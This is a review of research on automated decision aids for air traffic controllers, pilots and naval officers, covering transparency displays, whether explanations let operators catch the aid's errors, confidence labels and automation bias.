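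Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for an explanation by studying 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each solved the same right-angle conflict four times among other scenarios. Seven always steered the aircraft they had chosen to move behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. The controllers were less consistent in the details of their solutions, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay could therefore follow a controller's general approach and still propose a turn that the controller would not make that day.

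According to Westin and colleagues, the proposals in the Shannon experiment were a mix of exact copies and averages of a controller's repeated solutions. So the 25% figure is weak evidence that people distrust a machine even when it agrees with them.

The follow-up tested that possibility by telling five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. They rejected only one of 20 proposals, so it was almost impossible to detect a difference in acceptance between the two labels. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In questionnaires, the controllers rated the advice labelled as human slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical under both labels.

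### Matching answers, methods and displays

Westin, Borst and Hilburn define strategic conformance as a match in problem-solving style, covering both the solution and the reasoning behind it. The Shannon experiment matched only the solution. The supposed aid had no method of its own, and the controllers saw none of the reasoning behind a proposal.

A controller and a program can reach the same answer by different methods. Suppose a controller turns one aircraft behind another because she prefers to disturb only one flight, while a program recommends the same turn because it gives the least total delay. If a third aircraft is nearby, the program may instead recommend moving two of them slightly, because that causes less delay. A controller who had seen only the matching answers would have no reason to expect this.

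A machine and its operator can also share a representation, the form in which a problem is presented. In these experiments, clicking on an aircraft brought up a Solution Space Diagram, a ring around the aircraft with coloured segments marking the headings that would lead to a conflict. The basic version showed conflicts only for the aircraft's current speed. Another version covered all its possible speeds at once and showed each conflict as a triangle.

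The display may itself affect which method a controller uses. Trainees in the 2015 study tended to use speed changes more with the triangles, though the difference was small and came mainly from three people. Westin points out that the researchers had derived the "matching" advice from solutions made with the basic display. That advice may not have matched what the same trainees would do with the triangles.

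Zou and colleagues designed a route-planning program that uses the same kind of representation. It searches the safe and unsafe areas that a controller could see on such a display and favours straight paths with few turns. A controller could see which unsafe area a path bends around. But the program compares many combinations of turning points in a few thousandths of a second, so it does not work through the problem as a person would. The researchers did not test whether controllers find the program easier to understand.

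There is some evidence that a shared representation helps. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, a Delft thesis, reports an experiment in which ten participants used a display that also showed the constraints guiding a rerouting program. Seeing the constraints improved both their actual and their perceived understanding of the program's decisions.

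### Personal advice on a fuller display

Showing operators how an aid reasons may add little if it already reasons as they do, and more if it reasons differently. In an early test of this, the nine trainees in the 2015 study accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The triangle display did not affect acceptance, though the trainees said it made the reasons for a solution easier to understand. It showed the traffic more fully, but not why the aid had picked one safe solution over another.

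A later project, MAHALO, ran a larger test in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed data from 32 of the 34 controllers who took part. Each controller solved 36 conflicts, then returned some weeks later to supervise an automated agent that recommended headings. Some of its advice followed the controller's own habits, some the habits of the group, and some came from an optimising program that used no data from controllers. The display showed the recommended heading alone, the heading with a Solution Space Diagram, or both with a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft.

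Controllers did not consistently favour personal advice. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice. In the other Swedish scenario, they preferred personal and optimised advice to group advice. In one Italian scenario, controllers preferred optimised advice to both personal and group advice.

The labels "personal" and "optimised" only partly described how well the advice matched a controller's own method. Most controllers varied their solutions, and the researchers had too little data to train a personal model, so they constructed each one from six attempts at a conflict. For some controllers, the personal and optimised advice were similar. The optimising program also left about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft in Italy but more than 10 in Sweden.

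The fuller displays had no overall effect on how controllers responded. But Westin and colleagues found a difference when they split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario with the written explanation, the closer half typically left the recommended separation unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. Controllers could apparently use the stated distance to tell whether the advice suited them.

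This result is closer to the purpose of transparency than a general rise in acceptance would be. It is tentative, because the researchers made many comparisons between small groups and found no significant difference in most of them. The controllers were also correcting a departure from their own preference, which was not necessarily a mistake.

### The cost of sharing errors

Westin, Borst and Hilburn accept that conformance, which means matching the machine's method to the operator's, "will sometimes just reproduce human errors". The 2025 survey describes a related problem in automated driving programs that learn by imitating people. The drivers may not behave ideally, and recordings of their driving may contain no examples of rare situations such as recovering from a mistake.

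A worked example with invented error rates shows how much this could matter. Let m be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, h the share in which the person is wrong, and r the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that knowing the machine is wrong says nothing about whether the person is. The share of cases in which both are wrong is:

both wrong = m × h + r × √(m(1 − m) × h(1 − h))

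If the machine errs in 10% of cases and the person in 20%, and their errors are independent, both err in 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of cases. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors adds 0.5 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5 × 0.12, or 6 percentage points, so both err in 8% of cases. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases.

| In 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
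| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the machine wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Only the person wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |

The machine makes 100 errors either way. If its errors are independent of the person's, the person has the right answer in 80 of those cases and so has a chance to notice the error. With the correlation, the person is right in only 20.

The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong and uses average error rates over all cases. It also assumes that the person reaches an answer without influence from the machine's. People who see the advice first may do much worse, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. The formula does not explain the correlation. Two different methods can fail together because some cases are hard for both or because both rely on the same faulty data. The Shannon controllers received no unsafe advice, so their results cannot provide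 a realistic value for r.

Shared errors are also hard to notice because they look like agreement. If there are only two possible answers, such as left and right, and errors are independent, the machine and the person agree in 740 of the 1,000 cases, and both are wrong in 2.7% of those. With the correlation, they agree in 860 cases, and both are wrong in 9.3% of those.

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers about an imagined aid that proposed a solution to a conflict. All eight wanted an explanation if they had to write a report about the decision, and six wanted one to learn from the aid or to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment. Skipping the explanation is a reasonable way to save time, but it means that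 nobody examines the reasoning when the controller and the aid are wrong in the same way.

### When a difference is useful

A machine that reasons differently from the operator produces more disagreements, and each takes time to settle. In the two-answer example, there are 260 disagreements with independent errors and 140 with correlated ones. If the operator settles 90% of them correctly, 46 errors remain in the independent case and 94 in the correlated one. If she settles only half correctly, 150 errors remain in both cases, more than the 100 she would make by always following the machine. With independent errors, she has to settle more than 69% of disagreements correctly to improve on the machine alone.

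The students who steered simulated ships had trouble with this because they could see that the aid disagreed with their rule but not why. A disagreement is useful when the operator can see which fact or judgment it comes from, because she can then check it.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, an early study by Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk followed rules, while Falcon optimised the plans of several aircraft together. For any selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the program was taking into account. The controllers saw that Hawk was guarding against one aircraft catching up with another, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". They could trace Hawk's excessive caution to one decision about which traffic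 was relevant.

The display did not always show so much. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers would have returned to its own navigation, and they could not work out why. Falcon displayed complete plans, but one controller said there was "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and do not count the mistakes the controllers caught.

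They also found that controllers might not trust a program that was both transparent and safe if its work fell short of their professional standards. This distrust is reasonable if the standards are right, but operators can hold mistaken standards, as the students on the ships did. To settle a disagreement fairly, an operator needs to be able to question her own method as well as the machine's.

Zou (2025) concluded in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* that showing how an algorithm works can improve people's understanding, but that time pressure and workload may limit its use in operations. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a replay tool that links each conflict to the strategy the program chose and the changes it made to its plan. The tool's designers intend it for training and later review because they think so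 much detail would overload a controller during routine work. A controller could use it to learn where the program's method usually differs from her own, and then watch for those situations on duty.

In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn proposed an aid whose advice would closely match each controller's style at first, then gradually differ as trust grew. This might well get controllers to use the aid, but Westin later warned that matching advice can influence trust regardless of how well a system performs. Under the 2015 plan, controllers would get used to agreeing with the aid before it began to propose solutions they would not have chosen. From then on, they would need to see each departure from their usual method and the reason for it.

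## Displays that lead pilots and commanders to the evidence

A controller who notices that an automated aid has departed from her usual method still needs evidence to judge whether the departure was justified, and she has to find it while traffic keeps moving. Researchers who design displays for cockpits and warships have proposed several ways to lead operators to that evidence. Their experiments have mostly measured trust, which is easier to increase than an operator's ability to reject the aid's mistakes.

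### What a display can add to a recommendation

Suppose a storm has closed an airliner's destination, and an aid recommends landing at a smaller airport to the north. At its simplest, the recommendation is just an airport and a runway.

A roadmap would also show the pilot where to find the supporting facts: the wind in the airport's recorded weather broadcast, the runway length on the airport chart, and the remaining fuel on the fuel page. This would spare the pilot the search through layers of displays that Mosier complained about. In their 2017 review, Mosier and colleagues similarly ask for displays that let a pilot track the source of information and the reasoning behind it.

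They also describe a crew that such directions could have helped. In 2007, an American Airlines MD-82 was climbing away from St. Louis when a light came on because a valve in an engine's starter had stuck open. The pilots were not sure what the light meant and did not open the checklist for it. Moments later the engine fire warning sounded, which appeared to surprise the first officer. A label next to the light could have named the right checklist, but the pilots would have had very little time to use it. The pilots also kept interrupting the fire checklist for other tasks, which a label would not have prevented.

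Links to raw data shorten the check further. If the pilot touches the wind figure, the broadcast it came from opens. Mosier and colleagues distinguish information that a user "pulls" by asking for it from information that a system "pushes" unasked. The pilot has to pull the information from a link, so links help only pilots who already want to check. Those pilots must also take in what the record shows, which some of Manzey's students did not.

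A list of evidence for and against an airport would put the long runway and short flight on one side, and a strong crosswind and the lack of airline staff on the other. Designers have good reason to show the opposing items without being asked, because a pilot who has just received an answer may not look for objections. But the list can include only factors that the program evaluates, so a pilot might take a short list of objections to mean that the choice is safe.

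The display could also state assumptions and missing data, for example that the wind reading is 50 minutes old, that nobody has reported how slippery the runway is, and that the program assumes the storm will keep moving east. Mosier and colleagues want systems to show what their sensors cannot detect, such as birds or large animals on a runway.

A display of alternatives would show the other airports and how they scored. Luo, Du and Yang (2020), in *Enhancing autonomy transparency*, took this idea from design rationale, a practice in which designers record the design they chose, the options they rejected and the criteria they used. Seeing the scores also helps a pilot decide how much to check. A small error in the wind data could change the answer if two airports nearly tied, but not if the northern airport came first by a wide margin.

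Finally, the display could signal that a decision needs careful analysis. Mosier called in 2009 for systems that help people recognise when a quick, intuitive response is inappropriate. She had written in *Myths of ‘Naturalistic’ Decision Making in Aviation* (2007) that one of the most important functions of an aid may be to help pilots monitor how they are making a decision. She thought they would need this most when starting a new task or changing context, such as switching from a visual to an instrument approach. In the diversion example, the cue might appear when two weather sources disagree.

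Such a cue is a kind of alarm, so it has to be selective. Mosier and colleagues summarise simulations in which people supervised a drone with an imperfect aid. When the aid gave many false alarms, people began to ignore it and missed real failures. When it often failed to raise an alarm, they watched the gauges more closely but neglected their other tasks.

### The "Trust But Verify" design

*A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) combines most of these features in a design for naval officers. When an unknown aircraft enters the airspace around a group of warships, an officer must choose which aircraft to send to intercept it, such as a fighter on patrol, a surveillance aircraft or another fighter still on the carrier. Escorting the intruder takes more fuel than flying up to identify it by eye, and the most direct route may cross forbidden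 airspace. If the officer decides to wait 15 minutes, the fuel calculations change. The program would find and evaluate the possible interceptions (the "courses of action") and leave the choice to the officer.

St. John and colleagues pointed out that most laboratory studies make an aid fail unpredictably, so participants have to stay on guard all the time. Many real failures, however, are partly predictable. Their example is a device that warns drivers when they follow another car too closely. If it does not account for freshly oiled roads, where cars take longer to stop, it may not warn the driver of an unsafe gap. A driver who knows this can watch the gap more carefully on such a road.

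They derived two principles from this. Under "conditional trust", the operator adjusts how much to rely on the aid according to known conditions. For example, a data link may be down, bad weather may have made a sensor unreliable, or the designers may not have planned for the situation, such as the arrival of a new type of aircraft. The operator's own state matters too, since a tired and overloaded officer may do worse than a mediocre program. St. John and colleagues did not know how, or whether, a display should show the operator's state.

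"Qualitative verification" lets the operator choose how deeply to check. An officer might glance at the top-ranked option, compare it with the others, or open the data behind the scores. An officer with more time or more doubt could propose a plan of their own for the program to evaluate, or use the program only to calculate answers to "what if?" questions. The designers wanted the essential information always on the screen and the quickest check to be so easy that even a busy officer would do it.

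To decide what to display, they interviewed four former Navy personnel and identified 14 factors that affect the choice. They combined these into four:

- Range is the distance from the centre of the battle group to the best interception point. The program picks that point to keep the flight short, avoid forbidden airspace and enemy fire, and stop the intruder before it can release its weapons.
- Weapons is a three-digit number, so 123 means one Sidewinder, two AMRAAM and three Phoenix missiles.
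- Fuel is Low, enough to intercept, or enough to intercept and escort.
- Tanker shows whether a refuelling aircraft is too far away, in use, busy or ready.

This makes the display easy to scan but hides some of the reasoning. For example, if nobody knows what weapons the intruder carries, the program might assume that it can fire from 100 nautical miles away. That assumption affects the range figure, but an officer could not tell this from the figure alone. He would have to open the underlying data, and he would need a reason to do so.

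Officers could use electronic sticky notes attached to each aircraft to record what the program left out, such as "Inexperienced pilot" or "Needed for other mission". The next shift would see the notes too. They are a sensible way to handle factors that no designer could list in advance, though someone has to think to write them.

The designers drew four layouts, placing each of two formats either below the map or on top of it. One format was a table that gave each option a row with its four factors, a summary score and any notes. The other gave each option a "spider graph", an octagon whose sides bulged outwards in blue where a factor was favourable and dented inwards in red where it was not. The designers rated all four layouts themselves.

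| Criterion | Table below map | Table on map | Graphs below map | Graphs on map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the map | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Reading individual values | Good | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Combining the factors for one option | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Relating the factors to the map | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Good |
| Ranking the options | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
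| Comparing one factor across options | Good | Good | Mixed | Poor |
| Space for the map | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |

St. John and colleagues gave a slight edge to the table on the map, which had four good ratings and no poor ones. They noted that the graphs on the map might be better if relating the factors to the map proved very important. But none of the seven criteria addressed whether an officer would notice a mistake by the program. The designers had no test results and listed an evaluation of trust and complacency as future work. They had not yet added the indicators of missing and unreliable data, which conditional trust depends on. The paper clearly describes what a checkable display might contain, but it offers no evidence that officers would use one to check the program.

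### NASA's landing and diversion planners

Mosier and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Lyons and colleagues tested three versions of the Emergency Landing Planner with pilots. The program recommends where a troubled aircraft should land. One version gave only the recommendation, another added a statement of risk, and a third also explained the logic. Pilots trusted the third version most and the first least, and they strongly preferred to see the logic.

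That first study used a simple simulation and did not measure whether pilots checked the advice. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues reported a more realistic study in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Twelve airline pilots worked at a simulated ground station, each finding new destinations for six aircraft at a time. A planner built on the earlier program recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. Each pilot completed six scenarios under time pressure, making 432 diversion decisions in total across the group.

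The basic display showed the recommended runway, its length, the type of approach and the distance. A second display added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55%. A third also explained how conditions en route, on the approach and at the runway had led to that figure. Pilots could look up the weather broadcasts and approach charts with any of the three displays. The best option had at least an 80% chance of success for half the aircraft, but only a 40% to 65% chance for the other half.

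Trust again rose as the display gave more reasons (p < 0.05), but the pilots checked its recommendations less often. With the basic display, they looked up the weather or the charts for the recommended airport 62% to 65% of the time. With the two displays that gave more reasons, they did so 28% to 34% of the time for the easier landings and 41% to 44% for the harder ones.

| Pilots looked into other airports | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
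|---|---|---|---|
| Easier landings | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Harder landings | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Seeing the chance of success seems to have directed the pilots' attention. Without it, they explored alternatives about equally for easier and harder landings. Showing it halved their exploration for the easier landings, while they kept exploring for the harder ones. Adding written reasons made almost no further difference to how much they explored, even though trust was highest when pilots could see those reasons.

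This was a reasonable way to save effort if the planner's figures were right. But the figures estimated the difficulty of the landing, not how likely the planner was to be wrong. If the planner used an old weather report that missed a thunderstorm, it might show a 95% chance of success, and the pilots would be less likely to open the weather broadcast that could reveal the mistake.

The study cannot show whether this would happen, because the planner always recommended the best option according to its own calculations. According to the abstract, pilots agreed with the planner more when it was more transparent, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Sadler and colleagues conclude that their findings confirm that transparency is important in helping people rely on automated advice. The findings support this if the aim is to get pilots to use the planner, but they don't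 show whether transparency helps pilots catch its errors.

Pilots rejected the planner's advice somewhat more often for the harder landings (p = 0.046), although it had found nothing better. Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots believed the planner's estimate of the risk but not that it had found the best airport. To check, the pilots had to request an evaluation of each alternative. A ranked list of the airports the planner had considered might have let them check at a glance.

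### Reasons that raise trust without improving decisions

Luo and colleagues tested a display of this kind in a computer game with 34 people and analyzed data from 28 of them. Players searched a map of 16 squares for a gold bar while avoiding pits and a monster, and an assistant recommended each move. On half the maps, players saw only the recommendation, and on the rest they also saw every possible next square, the chances of each outcome there and the expected score. With this fuller display, players trusted the assistant more and adjusted their trust faster as they gained experience. Higher trust led them to accept more recommendations, and they scored higher when they did.

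Yet players could have noticed that the assistant's figures were wrong. It gave every square it had determined to be safe a 50% chance of holding the gold, so the chances for three such squares would add up to 150%, although each map held only one gold bar. Players still had good reason to follow its advice, because it sensibly ranked safe squares first. But the experiment shows that people can trust an aid more after seeing its reasoning, even when part of that reasoning is unsound.

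Explaining an aid's weaknesses can also raise trust in it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) studied people who used an aid to decide whether a picture contained a camouflaged soldier. According to Mosier and colleagues, people trusted the aid more when its failures were explained to them. The extra trust makes sense if the explanation lets them recognise when the aid is likely to fail. Otherwise, the explanation may only make the aid's errors seem more excusable.

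Mosier and colleagues describe two further studies of visibility, their term for how much a system reveals about its sources and reasoning. Letsu-Dake and colleagues (2015) gave pilots three displays for planning a change of altitude over the ocean near other traffic. One was complex and showed much of its reasoning, one was simpler but still showed it, and one was simple, fully automated and showed little. Pilots made correct decisions with the fully automated display, took less time than with the others and reported less workload. This shows that pilots can perform well without seeing much of a system's reasoning, at least on the cases in the experiment. It doesn't prove that hiding the reasoning helped, because the fully automated display was also simpler than the complex one.

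Dorneich and colleagues (2015) varied whether an aid gave a rationale and how good its information was. The rationale affected how well pilots felt they understood the aid and how much they trusted it, but not the quality of their decisions. Pilots trusted the aid equally with or without a rationale when its information was good, but trusted it more with a rationale when the information was unreliable, irrelevant or late. Well-calibrated trust should have fallen in those cases, because a rationale should make poor information easier to recognise. Under high workload, pilots tended to choose the plan the aid ranked first, even though information was missing and the plan was not the best. They did not notice that the aid had not accounted for something critical.

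### Explaining a recommendation and making it checkable

These results show that designers need to distinguish explanations from checks, which they often treat as the same thing. An explanation describes how the aid reached its recommendation, while a check compares the recommendation, or something it depends on, with evidence that could show it to be wrong. An explanation can lead to a check if it identifies a fact that the operator can look up, but even a fully accurate explanation may give the operator nothing to test.

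Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the aid's answer, and that describing its reasoning is not enough. Most explanations do not let people do this, and for many tasks no explanation can make the answer easy to verify. A printed maze is a simple case where verification is easy. Finding a route may take minutes, but anyone can follow a drawn route in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

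A diversion recommendation is only partly like the maze. A pilot can check the runway length against a chart and the wind against a broadcast. She can also judge whether the program was right to prefer a longer runway to a shorter flight, though another pilot might reasonably disagree. But she has no practical way to verify a 55% chance of landing on the first attempt, and a successful landing would not prove the figure right. If an explanation mixes these claims, she may trust the ones she can't verify more because she could check the others.

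The difference also affects which recommendations operators should check when time is short. Suppose a pilot has six aircraft to divert and time to check only two recommendations. One is wrong because it relies on an old weather report. If she picks two at random, she has a one in three chance of checking the wrong one. If the display marks the two oldest reports, and the bad one is among them 90% of the time, checking those two raises her chance to 90%. But if she checks the landings with the lowest chances of success, and the old report has made a dangerous landing look easy, she will miss it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a cue for checking has to track how likely the advice is to be wrong. St. John and colleagues asked for indicators of missing and unreliable data for this reason.

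Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The aid does not have to recommend anything. It supplies evidence for and against each possible answer the operator considers, so the operator has to weigh the evidence instead of deciding whether to accept a finished answer. The Trust But Verify table would come close to this if it kept the scores for each factor and removed the summary score and ranking.

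Miller's approach should make operators less likely to accept the first answer they see, as some pilots did when the flight-planning program suggested a poor route, but it could not supply a factor that the program left out. Busy operators would also lose the benefit of good recommendations, which in Skitka's experiment outweighed the harm from the aid's errors. The approach therefore suits decisions where the operator has time to think and the program is likely to miss something important. It is much less suitable for an overloaded pilot who has six aircraft to divert.

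### Time and clutter

Each feature takes up screen space and takes time to read. Mosier and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that pilots perform worse once clutter passes a certain point. A prominent item can also draw attention away from others that matter more. When the designers of the naval display put their table on the map, it covered part of the traffic. They could cover less by showing one option at a time, but then the officer could not easily compare the options. The small spider graphs also saved space, but a graph had no labels until the officer selected it, so he could see that something was unfavourable without knowing what.

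Time is even scarcer in an emergency. Some cockpit alerting systems hold back even critical alerts, such as engine failures, during the busiest phases of flight to avoid distracting the crew. A page of reasons would be far more distracting. Under a model of transparency by Chen and colleagues, which Sadler and colleagues cite, a display can leave out the reasons when time is short.

Pilots can learn some of how a system works in advance. After their experiment, Letsu-Dake and colleagues recommended help functions that pilots could use to study a complex system when nothing critical was happening, and displays that made the information needed to verify its output easy to find during use. In an emergency, a pilot who already knows how a planner weighs wind against distance can do without an explanation of the method but still needs to see the current wind.

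Pilots in the diversion study asked for much the same thing. Their most common complaint was having to open too many menus to evaluate a recommendation. Many wanted the weather for nearby airports to stay on the screen and the charts for the recommended airport to open automatically with the advice. These changes would remove several steps from each check without adding any explanation.

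## Mission planners and nuclear control rooms: experiments that vary what operators see

The planner in NASA's diversion study always recommended the best airport by its own calculations, so the pilots had no wrong advice to catch. Researchers studying uninhabited vehicles, such as drones and driverless trucks, have run experiments in which an automated aid is wrong on a known share of missions, so they can measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. In most of these experiments, people who saw more of the aid's reasoning accepted more of its right advice but did not reject more of its wrong advice.

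### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It borrows from Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. Chen and colleagues similarly divide what a display can show about an automated agent into three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 is the reasoning behind the action, including the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 is the predicted outcome, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

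Suppose an aid must recommend either a ground vehicle or a small aircraft to search an area, and arriving soon matters far more than saving fuel or staying hidden. The ground vehicle needs 40 minutes. The aircraft would need 34, but a thunderstorm on its path adds 14, for a total of 48. The aid does not account for the storm and recommends the aircraft. The table uses invented numbers to show what an operator could see at each level.

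| Level | What it adds to the display | What the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | "Send the aircraft. Goal: reach the area as soon as possible." | Nothing wrong, unless she works out both times herself |
| 2. Reasoning | "Aircraft 34 minutes, ground vehicle 40 minutes. Hazards counted: none." | The map has a storm on the aircraft's path, but the aid did not count it |
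| 3. Outcomes and uncertainty | "90% chance of arriving within 40 minutes." | Nothing wrong, because the forecast leaves out the storm too |

Chen and colleagues allow a display to leave out Level 2 when time is short. In this example, the operator would then not see the one line that reveals the mistake, but would still see a reassuring forecast based on that mistake.

They also argue against expecting more transparency to raise trust, because people should trust an unreliable agent less once they can see how it works. They would judge a display by what people do with the agent's advice. An operator can accept or override right advice, accept wrong advice, or override wrong advice and then choose either a better action or another wrong one. The experiments described below mostly offer two options, so anyone who rejects the wrong one picks the right one. Real operators often have to find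 the alternative themselves, so these experiments probably make recovering from wrong advice look easier than it is.

### Early tests with vehicle planners and a convoy

Mercado and colleagues published an early test of the model in 2016, using a planner that managed several uninhabited vehicles. The planner's fullest display included statements about uncertainty, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, count the study among those in which greater transparency made decisions more accurate without slowing them or raising workload. Participants also trusted the planner more and found it more usable. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, note that the effect on trust appeared only in particular blocks of the data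 and that the study reported no results on situation awareness, on which the model is based.

In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) counted how often people accepted wrong advice. Her participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Some saw no reasons for its suggestions, some saw a moderate amount of reasoning, and some saw further information that made the reasoning ambiguous.

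In her first experiment, the map showed events on the convoy's current route but nothing about the alternative RoboLeader proposed. Seeing the moderate amount of reasoning made people less complacent, but the ambiguous information made them more complacent again and worsened their performance. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. They rejected more recommendations whatever reasoning they saw, and the reasoning had little effect on complacency.

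The reasoning may have helped in the first experiment because it supplied facts that participants could not get elsewhere. Once the map covered both routes, they had less to gain from the reasoning. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used different participants, and people who reject more recommendations may also reject correct ones. But it could help explain later results from a task in which the map showed every relevant fact.

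### Right and wrong advice in the vehicle task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used a mission-planning task in a series of experiments. On each mission, a participant chooses between two vehicles that differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The screen gives the importance of each factor as a percentage. A map shows hazards such as rain or traffic, each with a number for its effect. A hazard counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path. An aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle. When it is wrong, it has either left out a hazard or miscalculated a hazard's effect.

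The most detailed display has a bar graph for each factor. Symbols above each bar show the hazards that the aid counted, with the amount it added or subtracted for each. If the aid has missed a hazard, its symbol is on the map but not on the graph. If the aid has miscalculated an effect, the number on the graph differs from the one on the map. Participants can therefore check every step. On some missions the aid makes an error too small to make its recommendation wrong, so participants can't simply reject its advice whenever they find a mistake.

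In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 people 120 missions each. The aid gave accurate information and the right advice on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the other half. Some participants saw only the aid's final scores, while others also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate. Accepting right advice counted as a success only if they got both right.

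With the calculations on display, the success rate when the advice was right rose from 88% to 94%, and the average time for a correct decision fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. The calculations helped most with the less reliable aid. People made less use of its right advice than of the more reliable aid's, but this difference disappeared when the calculations were shown.

The calculations had no overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. Participants who saw them rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. Those who used the more reliable aid without seeing its calculations rejected a similar share, 67%. The more reliable aid made an error on only 12 missions, and some of those errors were harmless, so each person's rejection rate is based on a handful of cases.

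Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the calculations when the aid was usually right. They could not confirm this because, unlike Manzey and colleagues, they did not record which information people examined. Participants might also have looked at an error without understanding it. If Gegoff and colleagues are right, this is a problem for real aids, which employers will usually want to be right more than 90% of the time.

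Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) had 131 students complete 100 missions with each of two displays. The simpler display showed only how much weight the automated aid gave each factor, and the detailed one added the aid's comparisons and calculations. The aid was right on 75% of missions. Students accepted 86% of right advice with the simpler display and 91% with the detailed one. They rejected wrong advice about equally often, 72% of the time with the simpler display and 73% with the detailed one. The original article swapped the two acceptance rates, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) explain in *Correction*. With the detailed display, students also decided about a second faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more.

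Before using the aid, the students practised on 20 missions without it and chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, they did so on only 72% to 73% of missions, despite having had more practice. The wrong advice probably led some of them away from an answer they could have found alone. The comparison is rough, because the practice missions may have been easier than those on which the aid was wrong.

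A graph with a missing hazard looks as complete as a correct one, much as the Royal Majesty's map looked the same with or without a satellite signal. To find the omission, the student has to check the map for hazards that the graph leaves out. A student who skips this step still sees a neat calculation in the detailed display and can agree with it. That would explain why people decided faster but caught no more errors, though the experiment did not test this.

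Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

### Confidence displays

A confidence label could help people decide which recommendations to check. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw a label with each recommendation, showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. The table shows how the students responded.

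| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per 100 missions | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |

The students clearly used the labels, taking longer over the less confident recommendations and rejecting more of them. But they did no better overall than students without labels. At the rates in the table, both groups accepted about 7 wrong recommendations in every 100 missions. The labels changed how ready students were to agree, but students could not tell from them which 20 of the 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations were wrong. A "highly confident" label on a wrong recommendation made the error harder to catch.

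Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that the two features worked better together. They had hoped that low confidence would prompt people to check the detailed display at the right moments.

Pharmer and colleagues had a similar result with ships. In their experiment with confidence figures, the aid recommended the wrong turn on 8 of 32 trials. Participants who saw the figures followed 61% of the wrong recommendations and those who didn't followed 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures varied only slightly, from 65–69% on the hardest problems, where the aid was wrong 41% of the time, to 75–80% on the easiest, where it was never wrong. Across both groups, people followed 81% of recommendations on the easiest problems and 64% on the hardest. Pharmer and colleagues think participants had learned from feedback after each trial that the aid did worse on hard problems,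 in which case the figures added little to what they already knew.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, and found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty as a rating, a ratio or a percentage. Wiczorek and Manzey had better results with alarms that indicated "potentially too high" as well as "too high".

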